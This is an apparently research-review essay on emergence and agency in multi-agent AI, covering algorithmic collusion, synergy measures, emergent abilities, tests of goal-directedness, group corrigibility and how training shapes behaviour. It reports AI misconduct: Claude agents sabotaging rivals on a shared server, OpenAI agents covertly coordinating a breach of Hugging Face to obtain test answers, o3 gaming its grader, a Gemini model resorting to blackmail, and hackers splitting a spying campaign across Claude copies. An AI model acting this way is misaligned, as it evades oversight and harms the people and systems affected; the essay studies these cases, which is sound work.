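Economists knew that patient sellers could sustain high prices, but they did not know that simple learning algorithms would learn to do the same. The exhausted commons was the least surprising case, since Hardin had described the problem in 1968. Arithmetic shows that overfishing can empty a lake, but nobody could have calculated how often GPT-4o would avoid this.

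In the server experiment, Anthropic wrote the conflict into the agents' instructions but did not tell them to commit sabotage. It had seen something similar in a real deployment, so it had some reason to expect interference. However, there is no known way to calculate Mythos 5's 98% truce rate from the model's network and the prompt without running the agents.

A weakly emergent behaviour can still be easy to predict from experience. Bedau notes that anyone who watches enough random starting positions in the Game of Life will learn that most of them soon produce a glider. Similarly, after 120 episodes, Anthropic could be fairly confident that the next group of Mythos 5 agents would make a truce in the same setup. Conversely, a surprising tactic can have a short derivation, as box surfing shows.

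### Measuring coordination in a group

Some researchers try to measure emergence directly. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tests whether groups of agents contain information that their members lack individually. In each round of a guessing game, ten GPT-4.1 agents each choose a whole number, and the group wins when the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot communicate, do not know the size of the group, and learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all react the same way, the total swings back and forth past the target, so they need to behave differently from one another.

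Riedl's main measure uses mutual information, written I(A;B), which is the amount by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B:

$$S = I(V_t;\,V_{t+1}) - \sum_{k=1}^{n} I(X_{k,t};\,V_{t+1})$$

Here V is the group's error, the difference between its total and the target, and Xₖ is how far agent k's guess is from an equal share of the target. A positive score means the group's current error gives more information about its next error than the members' separate contributions do when added up. This extra information is called synergy.

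For example, suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1, and let V be 1 if their choices differ and 0 if they match. In each round they choose at random, except that they keep V the same as in the round before. The current value of V then gives 1 bit of information about its next value, enough to predict it perfectly. Either agent's choice on its own gives 0 bits about V's next value, so the score is 1.

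A second measure estimates how much information about two agents' next guesses is available only from both of their current guesses together. A third measures how well three agents' current guesses together predict the group's next error, and how much they improve on the best pair's prediction.

Riedl compared the scores with those from shuffled data. One shuffle removed any stable roles by mixing up which agent made which guess. Another shifted the agents' sequences of guesses in time relative to one another, keeping each agent's habits but breaking the coordination between them. Riedl also compared three prompts, with 200 groups each. One contained only the rules, one also gave each agent a persona, and one added an instruction to think about what the others might do.

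Riedl found synergy with all three prompts on the first two measures, but the evidence for any single group is weak. On the main measure, only about 3.5% of groups had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. The result became highly significant only when Riedl pooled the groups, so it suggests a slight tendency toward synergy across hundreds of groups but doesn't show which ones were coordinated.

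Synergy did not necessarily help the agents with their task. On the main measure, the evidence for synergy was strongest with the plain prompt and weakest when agents were told to think about others. But three agents' guesses jointly predicted the group's next error only with that instruction, and even then the third agent's guess added almost nothing to the prediction from the best pair. Success rates did not differ significantly between the prompts. Neither synergy nor redundancy (the information that agents share) predicted success by itself, but groups with more of both did better.

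The main measure could also miss obvious coordination, and Riedl partly acknowledges this by noting that redundancy lowers the score. If a cartel of three sellers always charges the same price, each seller's price predicts the group's next price as well as V does, so the score is I − 3I = −2I, which can never be above zero.

Synergy also does not correspond to any of the four senses of emergence. The two agents that keep V constant show a lot of synergy, although their behaviour is specified, foreseen and easy to derive. Riedl warns against treating synergy as a sign of sophisticated cognition, because it also occurs in very simple systems, such as models of contagion.

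### When a sudden jump comes from the metric

Research on language models often uses "emergent" in another sense. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. This is a version of "not foreseen" that considers only one method of forecasting.

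Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a correct answer consists of ten tokens, and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The whole answer is then correct with probability p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
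|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3 | 2.8% |
| 90% | 1 | 34.9% |

The model improves steadily, but a score that counts only perfect answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. A small test exaggerates the effect. With 100 questions, the weakest model has about a 91% chance of getting none right, so it seems to lack the ability altogether.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics. When they rescored GPT-3 models' arithmetic by the number of wrong tokens, the jumps in performance became smooth improvements. They also created artificial jumps in image-processing networks through their choice of metric. But they stress that language models might still have emergent abilities, and that their criticism applies only to some earlier claims.

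*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects that one of the smooth metrics can improve without the model getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. It instead plots abilities against the model's error in predicting text, and reports jumps that remain under continuous metrics.

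*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether an ability is still emergent if it jumps on one metric but rises smoothly on another. The shape of the curve doesn't matter for emergence in Bedau's sense, which depends on whether the result can be derived without simulation. The jump in the table can be derived from a one-line formula, but a smooth curve might be impossible to derive without simulation.

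Experiments with groups often use all-or-nothing metrics too, such as whether a fishery survives for a year. If a single bad month were enough to ruin it, a group that fished sustainably in 80% of months would survive the year 7% of the time, and a group that managed 95% would survive 54% of the time. A big difference in survival could therefore come from a modest difference in restraint. But the fishery also has a real threshold, whatever the metric, because a collapsed stock never recovers.

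### "It was unforeseen, therefore it is agency"

Surprising behaviour tempts people to conclude that the agents have taken on a life of their own. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. The designers did not foresee the behaviour.
2. If designers do not foresee a behaviour, the training setup does not explain it.
3. If the training setup does not explain a behaviour, the agents' own goals do.
4. Therefore, the behaviour shows agency that nobody gave the agents.

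The second premise is false. Box surfing surprised the environment's designers, but it follows from the physics they chose and a reward for seeing hiders. The R pentomino's behaviour follows from an even simpler rule, and nobody thinks it has goals. The third premise is also false, because a hardware fault can produce behaviour that neither the setup nor any goal explains.

The argument would also make agency depend on what observers expect. A seeker that surfed in 2019 would count as an agent, but the same network running today would not, because people now expect it to surf.

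An agent's success in new circumstances, such as getting around an obstacle that it never met in training, is good evidence of agency. Such success may surprise observers, but it would be equally good evidence if somebody had predicted it.

### "It was predictable, therefore it is not agency"

The opposite argument is common among people who think that the training setup explains everything:

1. Someone could have predicted the behaviour from the training setup.
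2. If so, the training setup fully explains it.
3. If the training setup fully explains a behaviour, the agents' goals play no part in it.
4. Therefore, the behaviour does not show agency.

The third premise is the weak point, because many predictions from the setup rely on the agents' goals. The condition γ ≥ 1/2 follows only if we assume that each seller wants as much discounted profit as possible. Similarly, a commuter who catches the 8:15 every morning is predictable because he wants to get to work. The setup can explain a behaviour by explaining why the agents have a goal that helps to produce it.

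If "could have predicted" means "could have predicted in principle", the argument implies that human buyers and sellers have no agency either. Bedau points out that anyone with complete information could predict weakly emergent behaviour by simulating it. Chalmers thinks that a being who knew all the physical facts and all the facts about consciousness could deduce the facts of biology and economics.

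The argument is more convincing when an outcome can be predicted without referring to goals. In a simulation like Tierra, the rates at which two programs copy themselves are enough to predict which will outnumber the other, so assuming that the winner wants to survive does not improve the prediction.

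## What it takes to be an agent, singly or as a group

Even a thermostat is an agent in the minimal sense used so far, so judging whether an experiment shows agency requires a stricter standard. One such standard is based on how well a goal predicts what the system does. Others are based on how the system would respond if the world worked differently, or on what goes on inside it.

### Prediction, adaptation and representation

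The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguishes two ways of predicting a system. In the physical stance, the observer uses the laws of physics and the system's physical makeup. In the intentional stance, the observer treats the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and works out what such an agent would do. On Dennett's account, a system is an agent if an observer can predict it better from the intentional stance than from the alternatives.

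Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, discuss three examples of describing a system by its goal or by its mechanism. Newton's laws predict a falling stone's path better than supposing that the stone "wants" to reach the ground, which does not explain why the path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is colder than the setting, start heating" and "keep the room near the setting" are about equally simple. AlphaGo's policy network can play Go well without looking ahead. A mechanical description of it would list a huge number of apparently arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot. An observer's knowledge and computing power affect which description works better, so on this account agency is partly relative to the observer.

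*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a causal definition of an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to block a pipe is not an agent in this sense, however well it stops the water, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit is an agent, because it would change them if its customers became more sensitive to price.

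Their main example is a mouse on ice, with one square to its left and one to its right. It reaches the square it chooses 75% of the time and otherwise slips to the other one. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so the mouse finds it with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it heads right and 0.3 if it heads left. If the ice changes so that the mouse slips 75% of the time, these probabilities swap. The mouse is an agent if it switches to heading left once it has had a chance to learn about the change.

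A thermostat fails this test because it would still switch on the heater in the cold even if someone had rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. Similarly, they generally don't count a frozen reinforcement learning policy as an agent, but they do count the policy together with its training process.

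On representational accounts, a goal must be encoded inside the system and guide what it does. Even a thermostat meets this condition, since it stores a target temperature and turning the dial changes its behaviour. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) builds on the causal definition and also requires that the system can represent how actions relate to outcomes. A thermostat has no model of what heating does to a room, but a network that searches through possible plans would qualify.

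### Agent or device?

Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. An observer watches a system and compares two families of hypotheses. Device hypotheses are tables of rules that map inputs directly to actions. Agent hypotheses suppose that the system is pursuing some goal, perhaps with occasional mistakes. If the two families start out equally likely, then

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

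Here M_g is the probability of the observed actions under the agent hypotheses, averaged over the possible goals, and M_d is the same average for the device hypotheses.

The researchers tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. A device chose its next move based on its last move and whatever was directly in front of it. An agent headed for one of the balloons. The odds below follow from the probabilities they report.

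| What the triangle did | Verdict | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | 900 to 1 |
| Reached a distant balloon in 66 steps instead of the shortest 36 | Agent | 100,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The inefficient route gave stronger evidence of agency than the direct one, partly because the balloon it led to was hard to reach by accident. The random triangle counts as a device only because the method has no category other than agent and device.

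In another trial, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned towards another. It looked like an agent if the hypotheses allowed goals to change, and otherwise like a device. The same issue arises with the Claude agents that gave up their migrations after losing a contest. An observer who assumed that each had one fixed goal would underestimate how agent-like they were.

Kenton and colleagues object that this method considers only what a system actually does, so it could mistake the rock in the pipe for an agent. They add that it works badly when a system has very few possible behaviours, because a table of rules is then as short as any description of a goal.

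### Scoring a thermostat

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure the degree to which a goal predicts behaviour. For a known goal, expressed as a utility function U, and a sequence of decisions, their measure is

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \left(\log \pi_\beta(d_t \mid s_t) - \log \frac{1}{|D|}\right)\right]$$

MEG stands for maximum-entropy goal-directedness. The system's real policy π makes decision d in situation s, and |D| is the number of options. The model policy π_β describes how something pursuing U with competence β would behave, and is otherwise as random as possible. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the best option more reliably. MEG measures how much better the goal U predicts the system's decisions than random guessing does, at the level of competence that fits best.

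Suppose a room is equally likely to start cold or warm, and a thermostat turns the heater on or off. The utility is +1 if the room ends up comfortable and −1 if it does not. A faulty thermostat makes the right choice 80% of the time. For a single decision, the model policy chooses correctly with probability

$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + e^{-\beta}}$$

which equals 0.8 when β = ln 2. The score is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ 0.19. MacDermott and colleagues get the same figure for a mouse that heads towards its cheese 80% of the time.

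| Thermostat | Score |
|---|---|
| Always makes the right choice | 0.69 |
| Makes the right choice 80% of the time | 0.19 |
| Switches at random | 0 |
| Always makes the wrong choice | 0.69 |
| Switches correctly, but the heater is unplugged | 0 |

A thermostat that is always wrong scores as high for goal-directedness as a perfect one, because consistent failure is no more likely to be an accident than consistent success. An unplugged thermostat scores zero, because nothing can be goal-directed towards an outcome it cannot affect.

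A perfect thermostat gets the highest possible score for a choice between two options, but systems with more options or more decisions to make can score higher. One move chosen from the 361 points of a Go board could score up to ln 361 ≈ 5.9. The measure shows how much evidence of goal pursuit the behaviour provides, and a thermostat's two options limit that evidence. Reaching an easy goal also provides less evidence. When the researchers enlarged the target area in a small grid world, the scores of optimal policies for reaching it fell, because more policies would have done well.

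The score depends heavily on which outcomes the observer considers. If the utility function can depend on the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. This includes the policy of a thermostat jammed on, because a utility function that rewards being on fits its behaviour perfectly.

MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a system can influence its final goal only through some intermediate outcome, it appears at least as goal-directed towards that outcome as towards the final goal. If an agent in the server experiment could complete its migration only by changing the state of the shared server, it would score at least as high for controlling the server as for finishing the migration. An observer who saw only the behaviour could not tell whether controlling the server was a final goal or only an instrumental one.

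### Language models that could try harder

A system can fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't apply the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by measuring the second:

$$\text{goal-directedness} = \frac{R_{\text{actual}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{full use}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

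Each R is an average result. R_full use is the result the model would achieve if it fully used its abilities. The researchers estimate it by testing each ability separately.

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements of their heights. Suppose random choices would give an average of 15 cm, the model would average 17 cm if it measured as carefully as it could, and it actually averages 16 cm. Its goal-directedness is then 0.5, because it achieves half the possible improvement over random choice. This score differs from ordinary performance because a model that measures badly can still score 1 by doing its best.

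None of the models tested in spring 2025 was fully goal-directed on every task. Every model took significantly fewer measurements when estimating heights was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but then took only one measurement. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

The models' ranking stayed roughly the same across tasks, and it mostly matched how readily they rebuilt a fallen tower. Everitt and colleagues take this as evidence that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. But all the tasks involved stacking blocks. The researchers also measured only how hard the models pursued the goal in the prompt, and they acknowledge that training may have given the models other goals, such as finishing quickly. A model that measures each block only once may be pursuing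 one of these other goals. The models are long out of date, and the researchers left out reasoning models because those often invented the environment's responses.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) also looked inside a model. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a small model from OpenAI, find its way to a goal square on a grid. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly change its performance. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every trial.

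When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model picked up the key in 17% of trials, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Langosco and colleagues' agent also collected keys it did not need, but it had learned to do so in a game that required keys. This model may simply have associated keys with usefulness.

The researchers then trained probes, which are small programs for reading specific information from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map showing the model's position and the goal, as well as plans several moves long. The model's actions were broadly consistent with this information. After the model reasoned in writing, its internal activity contained less information about the overall layout and more about the next move.

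A representational account requires this kind of evidence, but it is incomplete because a probe can find information that the network never uses. To show that an encoded goal guides action, researchers need to change the encoding and check whether the model then pursues a different goal.

### Where the verdicts part

The table applies the three accounts to systems from the earlier experiments.

| System | Does a goal predict it best? | Would it adapt if its actions had different effects? | Does an encoded goal guide it? |
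|---|---|---|---|
| Trained hide-and-seek policy | Yes | Probably not without more training | Unknown |
| Q-learning seller, still learning | Increasingly | Yes | In a weak sense |
| Q-learning seller, after learning | Borderline | No | In a weak sense |
| Language-model agent fighting over a server | Yes | Probably, if it learns of the change | Plausible but untested |

The accounts disagree most clearly about the hide-and-seek policy. Like AlphaGo's policy network, it is much easier to predict from its goal than from its weights. But if the designers swapped the effects of the "grab" and "lock" actions after training, the hiders would probably carry on as before and lose. They might adapt during a game if training had taught them to use their memory that way. They coped with a fourth hider or a third ramp, but those changes did not alter what their actions did.

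The Q-learning seller will adjust its prices if customers start to respond differently while its table of estimates is still changing, but not once learning has stopped and the table is frozen. Calvano and colleagues' forced price cuts do not test this, because they changed what happened in one round without changing how prices affect profits. The rival's retaliation was part of a strategy it had already learned.

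Assuming that a seller has a goal also adds little to predictions of its behaviour once it has finished learning. With 15 prices for each of two sellers, there are only 225 situations, so anyone with access to the table could list the seller's response to each one. An outsider who saw only the prices might predict better by assuming that the seller wants profit. The seller's profit estimates guide its actions, but it has no separate model of the market, so it would fail the stricter representational test.

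Unlike the frozen game-player, a language-model agent can be told about a change. Kenton and colleagues mention this as one reason humans are easy to classify. An experimenter could tell the agents in the server experiment that stopping a rival's program now also stops their own, and see whether they still do it. Many of the agents changed course once they realised that the others had conflicting instructions. That suggests flexibility, but they were responding to what they had learned about the other agents' purposes rather than to a change in the effects of their own actions.

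Not every purpose requires settling these disagreements. To predict a system's next move in an ordinary game, we only need a goal that summarises its behaviour. If the rules might change, the causal test is more informative. If the system might behave well only while somebody is watching, its past behaviour is a poor guide to its goals, and evidence from inside the system matters more.

### Can a group be an agent?

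The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit set out conditions for group agency in their book *Group Agency* (2011). Like any agent, a group needs states that represent how things are, states that specify how it wants things to be, and the capacity to act on both when they do not match. It must also be reasonably consistent, which can be difficult even if every member is consistent.

Suppose three software agents must decide whether to undo an update after an outage. They agree to undo it only if the update caused the outage and undoing it is safe.

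| | Did the update cause it? | Is undoing it safe? | Undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each agent's own answers are consistent. The group could avoid this by voting only on the first two questions and deriving the third answer from them. It would then undo the update even though two of its three members oppose doing so. List and Pettit conclude that a group's attitude on a question can differ from its members' attitudes on it, even though the group's attitude depends on what the members think and how the group decides.

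Few of the groups in the experiments come close to meeting these conditions. Sellers that collude tacitly have no shared view of the market and no procedure for forming one. The fishing communities that voted on laws did have a procedure for deciding together. Groups of Mythos 5 agents, unlike those running on other models, usually chose correctly when the relevant facts were spread among their members, so they could form something like a shared judgement.

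The causal definition also leaves open whether a group is one agent or several. Kenton and colleagues' method identifies agents partly by their utilities, so it merges a human and a robot that share a utility function into one agent. The researchers treat this as an error to fix. Hiders rewarded as a team would raise the same problem. But the method can also describe a single learning system as two agents, an actor and the critic that advises it, or as one agent when viewed in less detail. Kenton and colleagues consider both descriptions accurate.

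### Corrigible alone, incorrigible together

A group can also have a dangerous property that its members lack. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) study this possibility for corrigibility, the willingness to accept human correction. Each agent can act immediately, wait for a human's approval or switch itself off. An agent is individually corrigible if, when all the other agents are off, waiting is at least as good for it as acting immediately or switching itself off.

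In their first example, two countries use AI systems to respond to cyber threats. The table gives the two systems' payoffs, system A's first.

| | B acts | B waits | B is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| A acts | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
| A waits | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
| A is off | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

When B is off, A gets 5 for waiting and 4 for acting, so A is individually corrigible, and so is B. Both waiting is an equilibrium. But if B acts, A gets 3 for acting and 2 for waiting, so both acting is also an equilibrium. Agrawal and colleagues call a group incorrigible if any equilibrium like this exists.

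Their definition is strict because it does not depend on how likely the bad equilibrium is. If A thinks that B will act with probability q, A expects 4 − q from acting and 6 − 4q from waiting, so it should act only if q is above 2/3. With these payoffs, the two systems would stop waiting for approval only if they distrusted each other quite strongly.

The researchers' more general model has no conflict of interest, since the agents and the human all receive the same payoff. The agents are unsure what that payoff will be, and the human sometimes makes the wrong decision. For a single agent whose uncertainty follows a normal distribution, waiting is at least as good as the alternatives when

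$$|\mu| \le \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

Here μ is the value the agent expects from its action, σ is its uncertainty, and β is now how unreliable the human is. The agent has little reason to wait for the human when it is confident (low σ) and the human is unreliable (high β).

If the value of both agents' actions together is the sum of their separate values, individually corrigible agents remain corrigible as a group. Even a small departure from this can change the result. Suppose σ and β are both 1, so an agent waits if μ is between −0.5 and 0.5. Two agents each expect their own action to be worth 0.4, so each would wait if it were alone. Suppose also that the two actions together produce a bonus of 0.15. If one agent acts, the other's action is worth 0.4 + 0.15 = 0.55 on average, which is above 0.5, so the other agent acts too. The same is true for each agent, so both acting is an equilibrium.

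Negative values have the opposite effect. An agent that expects its action to do enough harm will switch itself off without waiting. The definition also counts this as incorrigible, although few supervisors would object. The model assumes that the agents choose once, at the same time, and with fixed beliefs. Communication might help them coordinate on waiting, or help one manipulate the other.

In both examples, the pair is incorrigible because each agent plays its best response to the other. Neither the pair nor either agent needs a goal of avoiding human control.

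### Organisations and swarms

The same pattern appears with language models. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams on 12 tasks. The teams acted as either a consultancy proposing business solutions or a software company building products. They achieved the business goals better than single agents did, but followed the ethical rules less well. The gap remained when the researchers excluded cases in which a model refused the task, and it also appeared when people judged a set of examples without knowing which system had produced them.

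The transcripts suggest two causes. Agents working on narrow parts of a problem lost sight of ethical constraints that applied to the whole, and agents that behaved well failed to correct those that did not. Neither cause requires the organisation to have unethical goals. By List and Pettit's conditions, a team that loses a constraint when it divides up the work may be acting less like a single agent, because no part of it checks the overall plan against all the team's constraints.

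People can exploit this deliberately. Anderson recounts that a hacking group split a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks and gave them to separate copies of Claude. The campaign had a clear goal, but that goal belonged to the hackers rather than to the copies.

The OpenAI agents that breached Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 had coordinated without permission, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agents Coordinated via Makeshift Message Board Ahead of Hugging Face Hack*. Anderson gives two possible explanations for why the agents behaved worse as a group. Interacting with the others may have made each agent more misaligned, or the swarm may have been an agent in its own right, and less aligned than its members.

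Anderson also argues that rogue swarms will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them. An agent with an ambitious goal is more likely to need help, so it has more reason to recruit others. Ambitious goals may then spread further within the swarm, and swarms with persistent goals are more likely to survive attempts to remove them. Anderson admits that the OpenAI incident is mixed evidence for this, because the agents stuck to the modest aim of getting the answers to their tests.

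The opposing view is that a "swarm goal" only summarizes what the members want. In the OpenAI incident, the agents were all trying to pass their tests, so saying that the swarm wanted the answers adds nothing. Anderson's first mechanism also fits this view. If agents with ambitious goals recruit more helpers, large swarms will tend to pursue ambitious goals, but those goals come from individual agents.

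On Dennett's account, attributing a goal to a single agent also summarises its behaviour, so it is not a serious objection that a group's goal is a summary. The goal is useful if it predicts behaviour better than descriptions of the members do, but sometimes it predicts worse. For example, "the cartel wants to keep the price at 20" is a convenient description of eight sellers in the earlier pricing game. But if their discount factor is 0.8, below the threshold for eight sellers, each gains by undercutting the rest. An observer could foresee the collapse by considering the sellers' individual incentives, but not by relying on the cartel's goal.

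A group would be a better candidate for agency if it pursued something that neither its members nor the people instructing them wanted. None of these cases clearly shows that. Experimenters could look for it by replacing a group's members one at a time with new copies given different instructions, while keeping its shared notes and decision rules. If the group kept pursuing its old aim, they could ask each new member privately what it was trying to achieve. Members that named the old aim would have adopted it themselves, which is easy to reconcile with the opposing view. It would be much harder to explain on that view why a group kept working towards an aim that none of its members named.

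## Is the behaviour explained by the training setup?

Swapping out a group's members could show whether the group has a goal of its own, but not how it came to have one. Some people would say that only the second question matters, because if training produced the behaviour, goals have nothing left to explain. Their argument has three premises:

1. The behaviour raises reward under the training setup.
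2. Optimisation finds whatever raises reward.
3. If a behaviour follows from the setup, we can explain it without supposing that the agents have goals of their own.

This argument depends only on where the behaviour came from, not on whether anyone predicted it. That makes it harder to dismiss than the argument that predictable behaviour cannot show agency.

### Does the behaviour raise reward?

In games and simulated markets, the first premise is easy to check because the designers wrote down the reward. Seekers that surf on boxes see more hiders, and Q-learning sellers that punish price cuts earn more than sellers that compete. There are exceptions, such as Langosco and colleagues' agent, which collected surplus keys for no reward.

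The three Claude copies that fought over a server had already finished training, so locking one another out could not raise their reward. Anyone who explains such behaviour in language models by the training setup must therefore claim that an earlier training task rewarded something similar. That claim is hard to check because developers rarely publish those tasks.

A behaviour can also spread in training without earning anything itself. In a simple model of selection, the share p of a model's attempts that show some trait changes at each step by

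$$\Delta p = k\,p(1-p)\left(\bar R_{\text{with}} - \bar R_{\text{without}}\right)$$

where k sets the speed of learning and the two R̄ terms are the average rewards of attempts with and without the trait. Suppose a model practises selling. Half its attempts bargain hard and earn 10, while the other half bargain gently and earn 6. Lying makes no difference to what an attempt earns, but the model lies in half of the hard bargains and a tenth of the gentle ones. Attempts that include a lie then earn 9.3 on average, and honest ones earn 7.4. Lying therefore becomes more common, although it adds nothing, until almost every attempt bargains hard.

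A weaker, safer version of the first premise is that the behaviour, or something that tends to accompany it, raised reward at some point in training.

### Does training find it?

The second premise is too strong as well. Training can reinforce only behaviour that a model tries, and the hide-and-seek agents trained with small batches never learned ramp defence within their allotted episodes.

Several policies may also score equally well. Højmark and colleagues describe a program that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays but had learned to recognise which hospital took each image. That rule worked well on the training images.

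Which of these policies a model learns may depend partly on how widely each one works. *Physics of RL*, an essay built around a toy model of reward training, proposes that more varied training makes a model more likely to end up reasoning about reward, a strategy that can help in many tasks.

If 1,000 rounds of training are split equally among 10 environments, agents can practise a trick that works in only one environment for at most 100 rounds. With 100 environments, the limit falls to 10 rounds. In both cases, agents can practise a strategy that works everywhere in all 1,000 rounds.

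In the essay's calculations, reasoning about reward can become dominant even if it is very rare at the start, provided training is varied enough. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability multiplies the variety required by roughly the same factor.

Most arguments about what training favours are still qualitative. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It is meant to let researchers compare and test such arguments.

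Varied training might also strengthen habits such as securing access or removing obstacles, because these help with many kinds of tasks. The habits could then appear on a shared server even if no training task had involved a shared server. Nobody has shown that this happened to the Claude copies.

### Learning to please the grader

Højmark and colleagues tested whether reward training produces one such general strategy. A model that does what its developers intend and a model that does what it thinks the grader rewards behave the same way when the grader rewards what the developers intend. To tell them apart, the researchers had to make the model believe that the developers' intentions and the grader's rewards conflict.

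The researchers trained the model on invented documents instead of stating the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model might recognise the test and choose whatever looks best. In their first version, however, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a certain coding style and inferred that the leadership must favour it too. The researchers therefore taught one copy of the model two opposing preferences, such as a grader that likes one style and users who like the other, and taught a second copy the reverse.

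They measure the effect as a difference in log-odds:

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

R₁ is how often the model shows a behaviour when it believes the grader rewards that behaviour, and R₂ is how often it does so when it believes the grader rewards the opposite. In the promise-breaking test, the late o3 snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time under the first belief and 9% under the second. This is a log-odds difference of 4.2, which means the odds of breaking the promise were about 68 times as high under the first belief. The earlier snapshot's rates were 40% and 24%, a difference of 0.75, so the odds were only about twice as high.

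In 14 coding tests with harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks, the model also sided more with the grader as training went on. When the documents instead set users against OpenAI's leadership, or either of them against European law, how much the model favoured one side over the other changed little during training. The training therefore seems to have made the model more sensitive to the grader's preferences in particular, rather than to any preference it had read about. In a separate experiment, training another model to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

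The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after its reward training, but did not find the effect. If the toy model in *Physics of RL* is right, one possible reason is that Olmo's training was less varied than o3's, but this is only a guess.

### A product of selection can have goals

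The third premise rests on a confusion between where something came from and what it is. Natural selection explains why foxes are good at catching rabbits, but a fox that stalks a rabbit is also trying to catch it. Selection can't explain why this fox went round the left side of the hedge today, because that depended on what it was after and where it thought the rabbit was.

Training could give a model goals. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, suggests that when a behaviour earns a high reward, the model gets better at it and becomes more likely to act on the motive behind it. On this view, the setup explains the behaviour by explaining the motive. But a designed agent does not have to share its designer's aims. Page (2026), in *What AI progress teaches us about human psychology*, gives the fictional example of Agent Smith in *The Matrix*, who hates the job the machines created him to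 do.

The premise seems to fail in a real case, the late snapshot of o3. Its promise-breaking follows from its training, but we can best predict whether it will break a promise from what it believes the grader wants, which is how we make predictions about something with a goal.

But the reply doesn't show that trained systems are agents. Natural selection also produced oak trees, whose roots grow towards water, presumably without trying to reach it. We still need tests of agency to tell whether a trained system is more like the fox or the oak.

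### Imitating people and other models

The behaviour may come from the training data rather than from reward. Language models learn from novels, news reports and business memoirs with many examples of price-fixing, bluffing and revenge, and they may imitate the people in them. Training data are part of the training setup, so the setup could still explain the behaviour even if the behaviour never raised reward.

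A model that imitates should show the behaviour before any reward training, and sometimes when the behaviour gains it nothing. It should also be sensitive to how people describe the situation. GPT-4o made fewer attacks when the prompt called the grid world a game, which is consistent with this, though the result rests on very few trials.

The model may be imitating another model. Developers often train a new model on answers written by an older one, its teacher. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied a version of Google's Gemini that had been trained this way but had not yet had any reward training. It resorted to blackmail in a highly contrived scenario, while the other models in the comparison did not. Engels and Nanda traced the behaviour largely to the teacher. Having a different teacher answer some small sets of prompts removed the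 blackmail, but leaving those prompts out did not.

This result counts against the idea that this model must have been rewarded for blackmail, but it doesn't show that the behaviour began with human stories. The teacher may have learned it when it was itself trained with rewards. Engels and Nanda point out that once a teacher has acquired a behaviour, for instance through reinforcement learning, it is easier to pass on to later models. A behaviour rewarded in one generation could therefore reach the next through imitation alone.

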